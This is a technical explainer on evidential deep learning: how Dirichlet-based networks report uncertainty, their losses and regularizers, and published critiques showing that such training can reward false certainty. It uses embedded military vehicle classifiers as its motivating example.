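# Critiques of evidential deep learning uncertainty and what they mean for embedded military hardware

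## How an evidential network reports its uncertainty

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for training a single neural network to output both a prediction and a measure of how little the training data support it. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the name and applied it to a classifier, a network that assigns an input such as an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Military interest dates from the start, when the US Army Research Laboratory, where Kaplan worked, and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the research.

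An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions instead of a single prediction. Critics have argued that the resulting measure of ignorance is unreliable. Their arguments depend on small details of how the network computes this measure and what its training rewards, so this section explains the original design step by step.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili is at fifty-fifty on both, but a dictionary settles the second question, while nothing settles the first before the coin lands. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome and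 more data does not remove it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge and more data should reduce it.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the system can measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data has one feature and separate completely when it has two. If trucks and tanks look identical in a coarse thermal image, the uncertainty is aleatoric for that sensor, but a system with a second camera may be able to tell them apart.

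Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of a classifier's uncertainty may not matter much if the classifier must always answer. It matters when the system can decline to answer, wait for a better view or pass the image to a human. More training data won't resolve an ambiguous image, whereas an unfamiliar image is a reason to distrust the whole output and perhaps to collect new data.

A first-order distribution is a set of probabilities over outcomes, such as 70% truck and 30% tank. It can express aleatoric uncertainty, but it cannot express doubt about those probabilities. A weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain may be very sure of that figure or may be guessing from scant data, and the percentage alone does not show which. Expressing that doubt requires a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over first-order distributions. It might concentrate near "70%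 truck, 30% tank", or spread thinly over everything from "certainly a truck" to "certainly a tank".

A standard classifier gives only first-order probabilities, one for each class. The network computes a raw number per class, called the logit. The softmax then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Suppose the output is 50% truck and 50% tank. The image may lie in a region where the two classes overlap, or it may show something that is neither, such as a fishing boat. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) point out in their survey, *Prior and Posterior Networks*, that the two percentages cannot distinguish these cases. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that a network estimating the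 class probabilities cannot express how accurate its estimate is.

Softmax outputs on unfamiliar inputs are often more misleading than an even split between classes. Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten digit 1 in steps and tested LeNet, a small image classifier, on each image. LeNet classified the digit as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability in both ranges.

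### From network output to vacuity

The evidential classifier replaces the single set of probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, the usual second-order distribution for classification. For K classes it has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K, and its density at a probability vector p is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

where B(α) is a constant that makes the total equal one. The sum of the parameters, S, controls the sharpness: the larger S is, the more tightly the density gathers around its mean, which is α_k/S for class k. With every parameter at 1 the distribution is flat, and all possible sets of class probabilities are equally likely.

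Statisticians use the Dirichlet distribution to count observed labels. They start from the flat distribution, where every parameter is 1, and add 1 to a class's parameter each time that class appears. After eight trucks and nothing else, the parameters for truck, tank and car are (9, 1, 1). Each parameter minus one is the number of times that class has been observed, and the distribution sharpens as these counts grow.

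The evidential network uses this bookkeeping without actually counting labels. A camera rarely produces the same image twice, so there is no tally of labels for any given image. The network outputs a number in place of the count, and the method works only if training makes that number behave like a count. The steps are as follows.

1. The network computes K raw outputs from the image, as an ordinary classifier does.
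2. An activation function turns them into non-negative numbers e₁ to e_K. These are the evidence for each class. Sensoy and colleagues used the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.
3. Adding 1 to each gives the Dirichlet parameters: α_k = e_k + 1.
4. The predicted probability of class k is the mean of the distribution, α_k/S.
5. The reported uncertainty is u = K/S. Later papers name this quantity vacuity.

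Vacuity is 1 when no class has any evidence, and it approaches 0 as evidence increases. It comes from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with incomplete evidence, in which each class receives a belief of e_k/S. The beliefs and the vacuity sum to one, so vacuity is the share of belief not assigned to any class.

With the same three classes, truck, tank and car, evidence of (8, 0, 0) gives parameters (9, 1, 1) and S = 11. The prediction is 82% truck and 9% for each of the others, and vacuity is 3/11, or 0.27. Evidence of (0, 0, 0) gives a third for each class and a vacuity of 1, and stands for an image unlike anything in the training data. Evidence of (40, 40, 40) also gives a third for each class, but S is 123 and vacuity is 0.024. It stands for an image of a kind that appeared often in the training data and was ambiguous every time. A softmax classifier would output a third for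 each class in both cases.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, show why ordinary training cannot supply the missing information. If the exponentials of a classifier's logits are treated as Dirichlet parameters, the softmax output is exactly the mean of that distribution. With three classes, adding 3.71 to every logit changes the parameters from (1, 1, 1) to about (41, 41, 41), which makes the distribution sharper but leaves its mean unchanged. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the mean and so does not determine the sharpness, which is why an evidential network needs a different loss.

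### The loss and its regularizer

Write the true label as a vector y, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Sensoy and colleagues take the squared distance between y and a probability vector p, and average it over all the vectors p in proportion to their Dirichlet density. The average has a closed form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left[ \left(y_j - \frac{\alpha_j}{S}\right)^2 + \frac{\alpha_j (S - \alpha_j)}{S^2 (S+1)} \right]$$

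The squared term is the error of the mean prediction, and the other term is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The paper also derives two logarithmic losses but sets them aside because they produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results in trials. It leaves the theoretical reasons to future work. For the squared loss, it proves that the error term always exceeds the variance term, so fitting the labels takes priority over shrinking the variance. It also proves that the error falls when the correct class gains evidence or the strongest wrong class loses some.

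None of this keeps the total evidence low. As the paper notes, a network can fit the labels well with any amount of evidence for every class, provided the correct class has the most. Its authors wanted evidence to shrink to zero on images that the network cannot classify correctly, and for this they added a regularizer, a term that pulls the second-order distribution towards a flat one:

$$\lambda_t \, \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \tilde{\alpha}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(p \mid 1, \dots, 1)\big], \qquad \tilde{\alpha} = y + (1 - y) \odot \alpha$$

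KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula for α̃ resets the correct class's parameter to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes, however much evidence there is for the correct one.

The weight is λ_t = min(1, t/10), where t is the current epoch (one pass through the training data). It rises by 0.1 per epoch and stays at 1 from the tenth epoch onwards. If the full penalty applied from the start, the network might settle on flat distributions for images that it misclassifies early but could have learned to classify later.

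Suppose the evidence is (8, 0, 0) and the image shows a truck. The error term is 0.050, the variance term is 0.026, and the penalty is zero because α̃ is (1, 1, 1). If the image shows a tank instead, the error term rises to 1.50 while the variance term stays the same. Now α̃ is (9, 1, 1), and its divergence from the flat distribution is 2.12. The penalty therefore adds 0.21 to the loss in the first epoch and the full 2.12 from the tenth epoch on, which is more than the error term.

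Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, write the 2018 penalty as if it applied to the whole distribution, including the correct class. Unlike the original, that version limits the evidence for the correct class, so a result about one version may not hold for the other.

In both forms, the penalty acts only on training images. A vehicle classifier's training images include no boats, and no term in the loss refers to them. Ulmer and colleagues write that the designers of such losses expect a flat distribution on unknown inputs, but warn that the usual way of training does not reward this output.

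### Other scores, and how researchers grade them

Vacuity depends only on the total evidence, not on how it is divided among the classes. Two other common scores account for this division.

Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the first-order distributions that the Dirichlet distribution covers. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The subtraction removes the aleatoric part and leaves the part that comes from spread in the second-order distribution. Put differently, it is the amount one would expect to learn about the class probabilities from seeing the true label. For a Dirichlet distribution it equals

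$$I = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_k}{S} - \psi(\alpha_k + 1) + \psi(S + 1)\right)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

Differential entropy applies the idea of entropy to the Dirichlet density itself:

$$H = \ln B(\alpha) + (S - K)\,\psi(S) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k - 1)\,\psi(\alpha_k)$$

It is highest when the distribution is flat. Its values can be negative, and only comparisons between them mean anything.

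| Evidence (truck, tank, car) | Mean prediction | Vacuity | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.45, 0.45, 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.082 | −1.98 |
| (8, 0, 0) | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.077 | −2.81 |
| (40, 40, 40) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.024 | 0.008 | −3.64 |

The two middle rows have the same vacuity, though the evidence in one is split between truck and tank. Their mutual information differs slightly, and their differential entropy differs considerably.

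The main test for such scores uses out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, whereas in-distribution inputs resemble it. The related term distribution shift covers any change between training conditions and conditions of use, such as a new season, a different camera or a vehicle type that did not exist when the developers collected their images. Malinin and Gales treat the resulting uncertainty as a third kind, "distributional" uncertainty, alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Shen and colleagues count it as a form of epistemic uncertainty, which is the simpler usage.

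Researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, compute the score for each, and report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes AUROC as the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Halving every vacuity would leave it unchanged, but a rule such as "refer the image to a human when vacuity exceeds 0.5" would trigger far less often.

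How well an evidential network detects unfamiliar inputs can depend on which uncertainty score is used. Malinin and Gales trained one on handwritten digits and tested whether it could distinguish them from OMNIGLOT characters, which come from many alphabets. On clean images, mutual information reached an AUROC of 99.5 and differential entropy reached 100. They then added heavy noise to the digits in both training and testing, which made the digit classes hard to tell apart. Differential entropy still reached 99.8, but mutual information fell to 22.3, far below the 50 expected from guessing, because it usually scored the digits as more uncertain than the OMNIGLOT characters.

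The experiments of Sensoy and colleagues call for similar caution. Their classifier remained accurate, scoring 99.3% on handwritten digits and 83% on five classes of small colour photographs, where an ordinary softmax network scored 76%. On letters, which it had never seen, its predictions were closer to an even split over the ten digits than those of any rival method. But they scored every method in that comparison by the entropy of its mean prediction, because the rivals had no vacuity to report. This first-order score is the same for evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (40, 40, 40). The paper's direct support for vacuity is more limited. It consists of the rotated digit, where vacuity rose sharply past about 50 degrees, and curves in which accuracy rises as the system rejects more of its high-vacuity predictions.

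### The wider family, and the appeal of a single pass

Several related designs share the Dirichlet output and differ in where the evidence comes from. Malinin and Gales's prior networks train on a set of familiar images, with a sharp Dirichlet distribution as the target, and a supplied set of unfamiliar images, with a flat one. *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (Joo, Chung and Seo, 2020) proposed belief matching, which treats each training label as one observation that updates a Dirichlet prior by Bayes' rule, and trains the network to match the updated distribution. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) introduced posterior networks, which compute the evidence for a class as the number of its training examples times a learned estimate of how densely those examples lie around the new input. Because this density must integrate to one, high evidence in one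 region forces low evidence elsewhere, so the method needs no unfamiliar images in training. Other versions handle continuous quantities, such as distance, by replacing the Dirichlet with a different second-order distribution.

All of these methods compete with the deep ensemble. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several copies of a network on the same data, each with different random starting weights and the data in a different order, and average their predicted probabilities. They recommend five copies. The copies should agree on familiar inputs but can differ where the training data gave little guidance, so their disagreement is used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout needs less training and memory because it uses a single network, which it runs many times on the same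 input with random parts switched off.

An ensemble of five needs five training runs, memory for five sets of weights, and five forward passes (a forward pass is one run of an input through a network) for every image. Dropout saves the memory but still needs the repeated passes. A data centre can meet these demands by spending more on hardware. On a drone or a missile seeker, the processor may have room for only one network and time for only one pass before the next frame arrives, which would rule out an ensemble. An evidential network needs a single pass, and the vacuity calculation adds one sum and one division. This is the practical case for using the method on small hardware, and it would be strong if the score were as good as an ensemble's.

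Small demonstrations suggest that an evidential network can report uncertainty better than an ensemble. Ulmer and colleagues trained an evidential network and a 50-member ensemble to tell three species of iris apart by petal size. At a test point far from all the data, the ensemble still favoured two of the species, while the evidential network gave all three almost equal probability.

Evidential networks have done worse on larger problems. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, found that an evidential network with the ReLU activation and the squared-error loss reached about 36% accuracy on a standard set of 100 image classes, nearly 40 points below a softmax network. They trace the failure to training images for which the network outputs no evidence. The gradient of the loss is zero for these images, so the network learns nothing from them.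 Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using the same base network throughout. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network at detecting images very unlike the training data. The 2018 evidential classifier and the posterior network were among the worst methods in that test, and both did worse than the single ordinary network at rejecting likely errors.

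## What a truthful report of epistemic uncertainty would have to satisfy

A critic who calls an evidential network's uncertainty wrong has to say what the right uncertainty would have been. An ordinary prediction can, in principle, be compared with the truth. A photographed vehicle either is a truck or is not, so it has a true label. Some definite share of all the vehicles that could have produced the same image are trucks, so there are also true class probabilities, even if nobody knows them. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that there is no true second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over those class probabilities. Estimating a Dirichlet distribution from data would require a sample of different probability vectors from it, but a given image has only one set of true class probabilities.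 The spread of a second-order distribution describes what the learner knows, so two learners who know different things can both be right to report different spreads.

Critics have had to propose their own standards because no protocol for evaluating second-order predictions is broadly accepted, and the verdict on evidential networks depends partly on which standard they apply. As late as June 2026, *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cited the lack of such a protocol as a reason to exclude second-order predictions from its scope.

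A coin shows how the standards differ. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and must report the probability of heads, along with the remaining doubt about that probability. This is classification with two classes and no image. The two-class Dirichlet distribution is called the Beta distribution, and it has one parameter for heads and one for tails. The coin is easier than a real classifier in one respect, because it can be tossed many times with the same probability of heads. A network doesn't get repeated outcomes for any one image, so it has to assume that similar images have similar class probabilities. How broadly that assumption applies affects how much uncertainty should remain.

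### Uncertainty that falls as data grow

Bengs and colleagues set two conditions they regard as minimal. Let Q_N be the second-order distribution that minimises the training loss on N labels, and U a measure of its uncertainty, such as entropy.

1. Averaged over possible data sets, uncertainty never rises as labels accumulate, and at some point it falls: $\mathbb{E}[U(Q_{N+1})] \le \mathbb{E}[U(Q_N)]$ for every N, with a strict drop somewhere.
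2. As N goes to infinity, Q_N converges in probability to a point mass at the true class probabilities.

These conditions require epistemic uncertainty to fall toward zero as data accumulate, but they don't determine how large it should be after a given number of observations. Someone who counted every coin toss as a tenth of a toss would still satisfy both, yet after ten tosses would report about twice the uncertainty of someone who counted normally. Meeting the conditions is therefore only weak evidence that a report is truthful, though failing them is a serious fault. The next section shows the proof that common evidential losses fail them.

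A related standard is honesty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether a loss encourages the learner to report its actual belief. If the learner believes Q, reporting Q should give a lower expected loss under Q than reporting anything else. Squared error and cross-entropy have this property for first-order probabilities, and statisticians call such losses strictly proper scoring rules. This standard tests only the loss, so a learner could honestly report an absurd belief.

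### The Bayesian posterior

Bayesian statistics gives a definite amount of epistemic uncertainty. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses belief before any data, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under each candidate value. Rescaling the product gives the posterior. For example, if the prior on a coin's probability of heads is Beta(a, b), then after h heads and t tails the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + t).

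With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), seven heads in ten tosses give a posterior of Beta(8, 4). Its mean is 0.67 and its standard deviation is 0.13, so the coin could easily be fair. With 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the posterior is Beta(7001, 3001) and its standard deviation is about 0.005, so the coin is almost certainly biased. The evidential network imitates this counting. Evidence of (7, 3) gives parameters (8, 4) and a vacuity of 2/12, or 0.17, while evidence of (7000, 3000) gives a vacuity of 0.0002.

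The obvious objection is that the answer depends on the prior. Someone who expects coins to be fair might start from Beta(50, 50), which is what a uniform prior becomes after 98 evenly split tosses. After seven heads in ten tosses, their estimate of the probability of heads has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Neither person has made an arithmetic mistake, and after 10,000 tosses they nearly agree.

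The first condition of Bengs and colleagues is that uncertainty should never rise on average, but a confident, wrong prior can violate it. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts from Beta(9, 1), as if after eight heads, but the coin lands heads only one time in ten. The first toss will probably be tails, which raises the standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.11. The learner then has good reason to be less sure, so the condition seems too strict for learners with informative priors.

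For a neural network, the prior is a distribution over the weights. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the result as a posterior over hypotheses, where a less peaked distribution means a less informed learner. But few people have real beliefs about the weights of a large network, and Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, call the choice of prior quite arbitrary. Engineers also have to approximate the posterior because computing it exactly is infeasible. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, add that the usual guarantee of convergence on the truth as data grow assumes that the model can represent the truth and that the inference is feasible. The first assumption is often impossible to test, and they write that without it, the meaning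 of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unclear.

### The reference distribution

Jürgens and colleagues avoid priors by asking how much the prediction would change if the training data had been different. Take an ordinary first-order network, draw a fresh training set D of size N from the same source, train, and record the predicted class probabilities for an input x. Repeat this many times. The distribution of the recorded predictions is the reference distribution:

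$$q_N(\theta \mid x) = \Pr_{D \sim P^N}\big[\hat{\theta}_D(x) = \theta\big]$$

Here P is the source of the data and θ̂_D(x) is the prediction of the network trained on D. An evidential network trained on a single dataset should output something close to this distribution.

For the coin, "training" means computing the fraction of heads. If the true probability of heads is 0.7, that fraction varies across fresh batches of ten tosses with a standard deviation of 0.145, close to the Bayesian value of 0.131.

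| Standard | 10 tosses, 7 heads: mean and standard deviation | 10,000 tosses, 7,000 heads: mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior, prior Beta(1, 1) | 0.667 and 0.131 | 0.700 and 0.0046 |
| Bayesian posterior, prior Beta(50, 50) | 0.518 and 0.047 | 0.698 and 0.0046 |
| Reference distribution, true probability 0.7 | 0.700 and 0.145 | 0.700 and 0.0046 |

The two standards differ, though, because the posterior depends on the tosses someone saw, while the reference distribution depends on the true probability, which that person does not know. If the coin is fair and the seven heads were luck, the reference distribution is centred on 0.5. With a two-headed coin, every batch gives 100% heads, so the reference spread is zero after a single toss, even though an observer learns very little from one toss.

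Because the definition requires fresh data, Jürgens and colleagues tested it by simulation. They generated labels from a known curve, with the probability of one class varying between 0.5 and 0.9, and trained a small network on each of 100 separate samples. The spread of the 100 predictions at each point approximated the reference. Researchers with a real image collection cannot draw another sample of the same size, so Jiménez and colleagues divide the data into disjoint parts and train on each.

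The reference distribution also depends on the network's architecture, the loss and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge this and say the distribution should not necessarily count as the true epistemic uncertainty. They treat it as what one might expect from an evidential network with the same design as the ordinary network. This seems a fair way to test a method meant to express an ordinary network's uncertainty, but a poor general definition of epistemic uncertainty.

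Jiménez and colleagues extend the definition to cover random starting weights and data order as well as the choice of training set. In their simulation, they drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each. The members of a deep ensemble share one data set and differ only in their starting weights and data order. The ensemble's reported uncertainty fell below the reference.

Even the extended version leaves out bias, the error that retrained networks have in common. Jiménez and colleagues fitted an ensemble of ten networks to a curve that oscillates sharply in one region, where the data had almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, so the epistemic estimate stayed low where the prediction was wrong, and the error showed up as aleatoric uncertainty. The same could happen when a vehicle classifier is shown a boat. Fresh samples of vehicle images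 contain no boats, so every retrained network might confidently classify the boat as a truck, and the reference distribution would then be narrow.

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately. Estimates from evidential networks cannot safely be treated as lower bounds, because the regularizer can also push the reported uncertainty too high.

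### Standards that can be checked on groups of inputs

A group of images can have a true second-order distribution, even though a single image has none. Ahdritz and colleagues group all inputs for which a predictor reports the same distribution. True class probabilities vary from input to input within a group, and the predictor is higher-order calibrated if the distribution it reports for each group matches that variation.

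Their example is a model that predicts from an X-ray that a patient has a 50% chance of needing a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly show a need for a cast and half clearly show no need. In the first case the correct report is a point mass at 50%, and in the second it is an even mixture of 0% and 100%. One label per scan can't distinguish the two cases, but two independent labels per scan can, because ambiguous scans produce disagreeing pairs half the time and clear scans never do.

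This standard needs no prior and makes no assumption about the data source, but it does need repeated labels for the same input. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest asking several experts, but concede that some outcomes happen only once. Military imagery would often have this problem. A second analyst can label the same picture, but the disagreement between analysts may not match the true odds that the object is a tank.

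Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test that works with single labels, for problems with two classes. It also groups inputs by their report. A model is epistemically calibrated if the variance it reports equals the expected squared error of predictions drawn from its second-order distribution, measured against the true frequency r in the group. The requirement sounds stronger than it is. For a report with mean m and variance V,

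$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi - r)^2\big] = V + (m - r)^2$$

where φ is a prediction drawn from the report. The two sides of Hoarau's condition therefore agree whenever m equals r, whatever V is. In the X-ray example, a point mass at 50% passes even when every scan is clear. The test can find groups where the mean is off, including groups that share a mean and differ in spread, which ordinary calibration can miss. It cannot show that the spread itself has the right size. Hoarau applied it to Bayesian models, ensembles and dropout, but not to an evidential network.

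### The dispute over mutual information

A deployed system usually needs one number, but even a truthful distribution can be summarised in several ways. When total uncertainty is split into the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, mutual information is a common measure of the epistemic part. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that it measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. With two classes, a flat distribution over the class probabilities has a mutual information of only 0.28 bits. An even mixture of "certainly heads" and "certainly tails" has the maximum of 1.00 bit, although anyone who has narrowed the possibilities to those two knows a good deal.

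They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even when the outcome is random. In their experiments, shrinking images of handwritten digits to about 3 by 3 pixels ruined a deep ensemble's accuracy, but its epistemic score stayed very low.

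The objection to adding the parts still applies to the 2018 evidential classifier, but the example of the two extremes matters less for it than for an ensemble. Every Dirichlet parameter in that design is at least 1, so the distribution cannot represent two opposed certainties, and with two classes its mutual information is highest when it is flat.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) partly defend mutual information in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They treat it as an estimate of how far predictive uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and show that the estimate can be badly off. For the coin, Beta(8, 4) has a mutual information of 0.057 bits. If the true probability is 0.7, unlimited tosses would reduce the entropy of the prediction by 0.037 bits, but if the coin is fair, they would increase it by 0.082 bits. Even when the estimate is wrong, mutual information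 can be useful for choosing which data to collect next, perhaps because it tracks what the model will learn from the next few labels better than what it will learn in the long run.

### Absolute and relative readings

An absolute reading of an uncertainty score treats its value as meaningful for a single input. Reporting that "the standard deviation is 0.13" relies on an absolute reading, and so does a rule, fixed in advance, that a human must see every image with vacuity above 0.4. A relative reading uses only the order of the scores, for example to say that one image is less familiar than another.

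The posterior and the reference distribution are standards for the absolute values of uncertainty estimates. Estimates that fail these standards can still rank inputs usefully, and Jürgens and colleagues note that tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs need only the ranking. A later section examines how well evidential rankings work. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a high AUROC does not show that the values are right. A designer who has only a trustworthy ranking can still set a handoff threshold by running the network on images with known contents and finding the vacuity above which errors become too frequent. Because the threshold is based on those images, it may not hold when the camera, the season or the targets change.

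## Why training on labels rewards false certainty

Whichever standard of truthful uncertainty one prefers, training will meet it only if a truthful report lowers the loss. Bengs and colleagues argue that the usual evidential losses reward something else. Without a regularizer, these losses are lowest when the network reports no epistemic uncertainty at all, however little data it has seen. The argument has four premises:

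1. Each training image comes with one label, and the loss compares the network's second-order distribution Q with that label.
2. The loss is an ordinary first-order loss L₁, averaged over the probability vectors p that Q covers: $L_2(Q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[L_1(p, y)]$.
3. L₁ is convex, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex.
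4. The network can make Q as narrow as it needs to.

The 2018 classifier meets all four when λ, the weight of its regularizer, is zero.

### Why spread costs loss

For squared error, the conclusion follows from a few lines of algebra. Let p̄ be the mean of Q. Write y − p as (y − p̄) + (p̄ − p), square it, and average over Q. The cross term vanishes because p̄ − p averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\,\|y - p\|^2 = \|y - \bar p\|^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}(p_k)$$

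These are the error and variance terms of the 2018 loss, but the split holds for any distribution Q, not only a Dirichlet. Shrinking Q to a single point at its mean removes the variance and leaves the error unchanged, so any spread in Q increases the loss.

Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten. The Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior, Beta(8, 4), has an average loss of 0.456 over the ten tosses. Beta(7000, 3000), which would be appropriate after 10,000 tosses, has an average loss of 0.420. Nearly all of the difference comes from the variance term. After a single toss that lands heads, complete certainty that the coin always lands heads has the lowest loss.

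The average loss also depends only on the fraction of heads, not on the number of tosses. Any given report therefore has the same average loss after seven heads in ten tosses as after 7,000 in 10,000, so the same report minimizes the loss in both cases, even though ten tosses should leave much more doubt.

Bengs and colleagues interpret the loss by imagining a learner that draws one prediction at random from Q and incurs the loss on that draw. The random draw only adds error, so the learner does better by always submitting the mean. Similarly, someone who thinks an object has a 70% chance of being a truck, and guesses "truck" 70% of the time, will be wrong 42% of the time. Always guessing "truck" reduces the error to 30%, so a penalty for wrong guesses gives that person no reason to reveal the 70%. In the same way, a loss on predicted probabilities gives the learner no incentive to express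 uncertainty about them.

For other convex losses, Jensen's inequality replaces the algebra:

$$L_1(\bar p, y) \le \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[L_1(p, y)]$$

The proof replaces any distribution Q with a point mass at its mean. By the inequality, this does not raise the loss on any label, so it cannot raise the average loss over the data set. Therefore, no spread-out distribution can have a lower average loss than the best point mass, which is at the prediction an ordinary first-order learner would make. For the coin, that prediction is the observed fraction of heads.

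This breaks the first of the two conditions that Bengs and colleagues set for a suitable loss. Uncertainty must fall at some point as data accumulate, and it cannot fall if it starts at zero. The second condition, convergence on the truth, still holds for the coin, because the fraction of heads approaches the true probability. The false certainty is harmful while data are scarce, when a report of uncertainty would be most useful.

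The paper's simulation supports this. Bengs and colleagues generated between 10 and 100,000 tosses of two coins, one fair and one with a 5% chance of heads. They then searched among all mixtures of two Dirichlet distributions for the second-order distribution with the lowest squared-error loss. With λ at zero, the best distribution had an entropy of 0.000 at every sample size, compared with 9.97 for a flat distribution.

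The form of the result depends on the loss being convex. With a concave loss, which researchers occasionally use for robustness to bad data, the best report is a point mass at an extreme. After seven heads in ten flips, the best report would be certainty that the coin always lands heads, even though the three tails rule that out.

Jürgens and colleagues extend the theorem to networks, which must produce a separate output for every image. They assume a network flexible enough to approximate any assignment of second-order distributions to inputs. Using Jensen's inequality for each input, they prove that one way to minimise the loss is to output a point mass at every training input. Their proof covers continuous quantities and counts as well as classes.

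Real networks have limited flexibility, but it is enough to create the problem. If a network takes the exponential of each logit as a Dirichlet parameter, as many do, adding the same positive constant to every logit sharpens the distribution without moving its mean. The network can always lower its loss this way, without getting any better at telling trucks from tanks, so no finite setting of the weights minimizes the loss. Each extra unit of evidence does lower the loss by less than the one before, because for a fixed mean the variance term is proportional to 1/(S + 1), where S is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters.

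These results determine the best output only for training images, so they don't imply that a vehicle classifier will assign high evidence to an image of a boat. The network's output for such an image is a side effect of how it extrapolates from the training data.

### When the average sits inside the logarithm

Some evidential methods drop the second premise. They average the predictions first and then apply the loss to the average. With cross-entropy, the two orders give

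$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[-\ln p_y] = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\ln \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[p_y] = \ln S - \ln \alpha_y$$

for a Dirichlet distribution, where ψ is the digamma function. In the expression on the left the average is outside the logarithm, and spread costs loss as before. In the expression on the right the average is inside, and the loss depends only on the mean α_y/S.

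The table gives the average loss over ten tosses with seven heads.

| Report | Standard deviation | Squared error, average outside | Cross-entropy, average outside | Cross-entropy, average inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 4), the Bayesian posterior | 0.131 | 0.456 | 0.655 | 0.613 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.138 | 0.458 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.046 | 0.424 | 0.616 | 0.611 |
| Beta(700, 300) | 0.014 | 0.420 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
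| Point mass at 0.7 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

In the last column, every report with a mean of 0.7 has the same loss. The posterior has a slightly higher loss only because its mean is 0.67.

Jürgens and colleagues state this as a theorem about the map from Dirichlet parameters to predicted class probabilities. Many different parameters give the same probabilities, so a network that minimises the loss could report almost any amount of epistemic uncertainty. The network can reach exactly the same class probabilities as an ordinary softmax classifier, so the second-order output doesn't improve the fit. The loss no longer favours certainty, but it doesn't favour the right amount of uncertainty either, so the reported spread depends on the starting weights and the path of training.

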